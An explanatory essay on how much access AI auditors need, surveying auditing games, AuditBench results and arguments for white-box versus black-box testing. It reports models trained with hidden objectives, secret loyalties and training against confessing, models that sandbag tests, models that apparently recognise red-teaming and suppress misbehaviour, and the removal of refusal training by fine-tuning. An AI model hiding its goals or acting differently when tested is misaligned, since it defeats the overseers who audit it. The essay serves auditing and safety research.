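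Knowing how a model was trained helps the tester decide where to look first. For example, Casper and colleagues note that if a company takes its training data from an unrepresentative group of people, this suggests particular social biases to test for. The company's own test results also help, because auditors can spend their time on whatever it hasn't tested.

A tester who knows the intended behaviour can tell which replies are failures, as Finifter could from the contest's specification, and can turn some of the rules into something like invariants.

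With a model's weights, a tester can measure activity inside the model, retrain it, or calculate which changes to a message would most affect the reply. But the weights contain no comments and don't show why the makers chose anything. An auditor with a program's source code can examine the program and also learn much of its design, while a tester with a model's weights can mostly just examine the model. White-box tests of models are therefore weak evidence about the value of knowing a model's design, unless the testers also had the training data or documentation.

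### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can tell whether an audit succeeded, which is rarely possible with a real product.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever the documents said reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

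This is the most direct evidence that access matters, but only one team had less access, and that team may have been weaker or unlucky. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which they needed. The training data may have helped more than it usually would, since it contained documents that described the errors in plain words. A company's real training data is far larger and wouldn't include descriptions of a flaw that arose by accident.

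*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team examined ten models to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Black-box access proved insufficient. The researchers couldn't calculate a detection rate from ten models and one team, and a team can't repeat a blind game once it knows the answers. They didn't try several promising techniques for looking inside the models until after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that success then is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

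### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the same game blind many times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this in *AuditBench* to measure how much different tools help. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, training on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. Many of the models then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method.

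An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, since a client would soon drop a human auditor who got nine out of ten findings wrong.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
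|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| White-box: a way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Black-box: summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Black-box: a second model that writes many openings for replies, which the target must continue | 51.6% |
| Black-box: a second model that sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
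| Black-box: a second model that writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role, where its training to hide the behaviour may not apply. But without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%. The improvement therefore came from trying many different prompts. Mulla and colleagues' red-teamers also did better when they used programs to send messages, though they chose their own methods.

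White-box tools helped only with some models. For models trained on documents, with the weaker method of training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often used some tools too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from what it saw. Bryant's reverse engineers also got stuck when they had no hypothesis.

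The results therefore measure how well one fairly small model uses white-box tools, and a specialist in model internals might get more out of the tools. The sandbagging researchers still considered people better than agents at detection. But a company that buys an automated audit in 2026 shouldn't assume that access to the weights will improve the result, because an agent with the wrong tool can do worse than one that only chats with the model.

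Different tools also suited different behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using ordinary chat, but its successes fell from 60 to 37 on a behaviour concerning animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits to its standard instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Auditors have to decide what to look for, as Finifter did when he listed likely types of flaw before reading any code.

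*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) varies what the auditor knows about the flaw itself. The researchers trained models of several sizes to be secretly loyal to someone under certain conditions. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew which conditions triggered it. Detection rose modestly once the auditor also knew whom the model favoured. Each detection rate comes from 30 replies, so a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced no detections.

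In this experiment, knowing when to look helped less than knowing what to look for. A tester with a short list of people or organisations that a model might favour could try each one, treating it as a flaw hypothesis in the original sense of the term. Without such a list, the number of possibilities is enormous. Petri's automated judge didn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones, although people reading the transcripts could see the difference. Some of what black-box audits miss may therefore already be visible in the models' replies.

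### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives a tester some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents, source code and the company's own test results. They use "white-box" to mean access to the model itself, including the ability to retrain it.

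They mainly argue that sending messages to a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Testers choose messages they think are relevant, so they may miss failures triggered by text that no person would write. With white-box access, a program can search for such text directly.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. From outside, she can only collect examples and judge whether the answers look biased. With access to the inside, she can train a classifier, a small program that predicts the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. Success would prove little, though, because the model's internal activity can reflect a user's politics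 without affecting its answers.

Retraining shows what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have undone much of this training with a small number of new examples. An auditor who can only send messages may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has learned not to show. This matters most if a company publishes the weights, lets customers retrain the model, or has the weights stolen.

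According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), there is growing evidence that capable models can recognise red-teaming and suppress their misbehaviour, so finding no failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. The paper proposes checking whether a model's internal activity shows that it can tell a test from real use. As with the user's politics, such a check can show that the model has the information, but not that it acts on it.

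AuditBench complicates the argument for deeper access, because its white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They would presumably reply that a tester with full access loses nothing, since she can still send messages. That is true of a careful person with enough time, but the extra tools sometimes distracted AuditBench's agent, even though it could also use ordinary chat.

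Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, and Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. On-site inspection already happens in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, and contracts and conflict-of-interest laws already bind financial auditors. But designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem, and some seemingly harmless results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

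By 2026, proposals for auditors' access included the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see model internals, training processes, and records of how a company divides its computing power and makes decisions, and to interview its staff. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. Auditors' access would depend on which of four levels of confidence the audit is supposed to provide.

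Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all the most capable AI systems. They say the leading companies should soon move to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the two highest levels. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, since someone who hopes for a job at a company may be reluctant to criticise it.

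### Reasons to keep testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but doesn't claim it is always enough. It mainly argues that replies to messages show how the system behaves, while an auditor who studies documents or training data may learn little about the system customers use. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and put fewer secrets at risk. The main argument is weaker if a model behaves differently during tests, but it is still a good reason to test the finished product as well as read about it.

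Knowing a system's design can also narrow a search. Finifter read only the code that the contest teams had written, not the frameworks underneath it. The attack tool didn't distinguish between the two and found eight flaws in the frameworks. Votipka's in-house testers risked something similar, because they could adopt the developers' beliefs along with their knowledge. Austin ran the unplanned tests first so that results from the other methods wouldn't influence the testers. AI auditors could likewise test a model from outside before they read the company's documents, because they can't forget the documents afterwards.

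Another objection to deep access is that it's unrealistic, because someone trying to cheat the shop's refund agent has neither the weights nor the system prompt. A black-box test gives a better idea of what such a person could achieve in a week. But attackers can also develop attacks on models with public weights and then use them on closed models. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models were developed this way. Attackers also have more time than testers, and extra access helps testers make up for that.

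The argument from realism applies only when the threat is an attacker. In Marks's game and in *AuditBench*, the danger came from the model itself. An auditor checking whether a model is hiding an ability or favouring someone needs whatever access gives her the best chance of finding out, regardless of what an attacker could see.

It's also hard to know how well results from planted flaws apply to natural ones. The auditors in these games knew there was probably something to find, but a company's model may contain no hidden objective. Planting a flaw can also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which simple techniques for looking inside models revealed the documents that researchers had used to train in a behaviour. Their own agent found behaviours much more easily in models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. That tool's advantage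 largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, which may make the flaws harder to find than accidental ones. A company's model that flatters its users probably hasn't been trained to hide this, and anyone who chats with it for a while may notice. The agent reliably identified the flattering models in *AuditBench* with ordinary chat. The 35.5% success rate averages over such obvious behaviours and much subtler ones, so it can't be used to estimate how many natural flaws an audit would catch.
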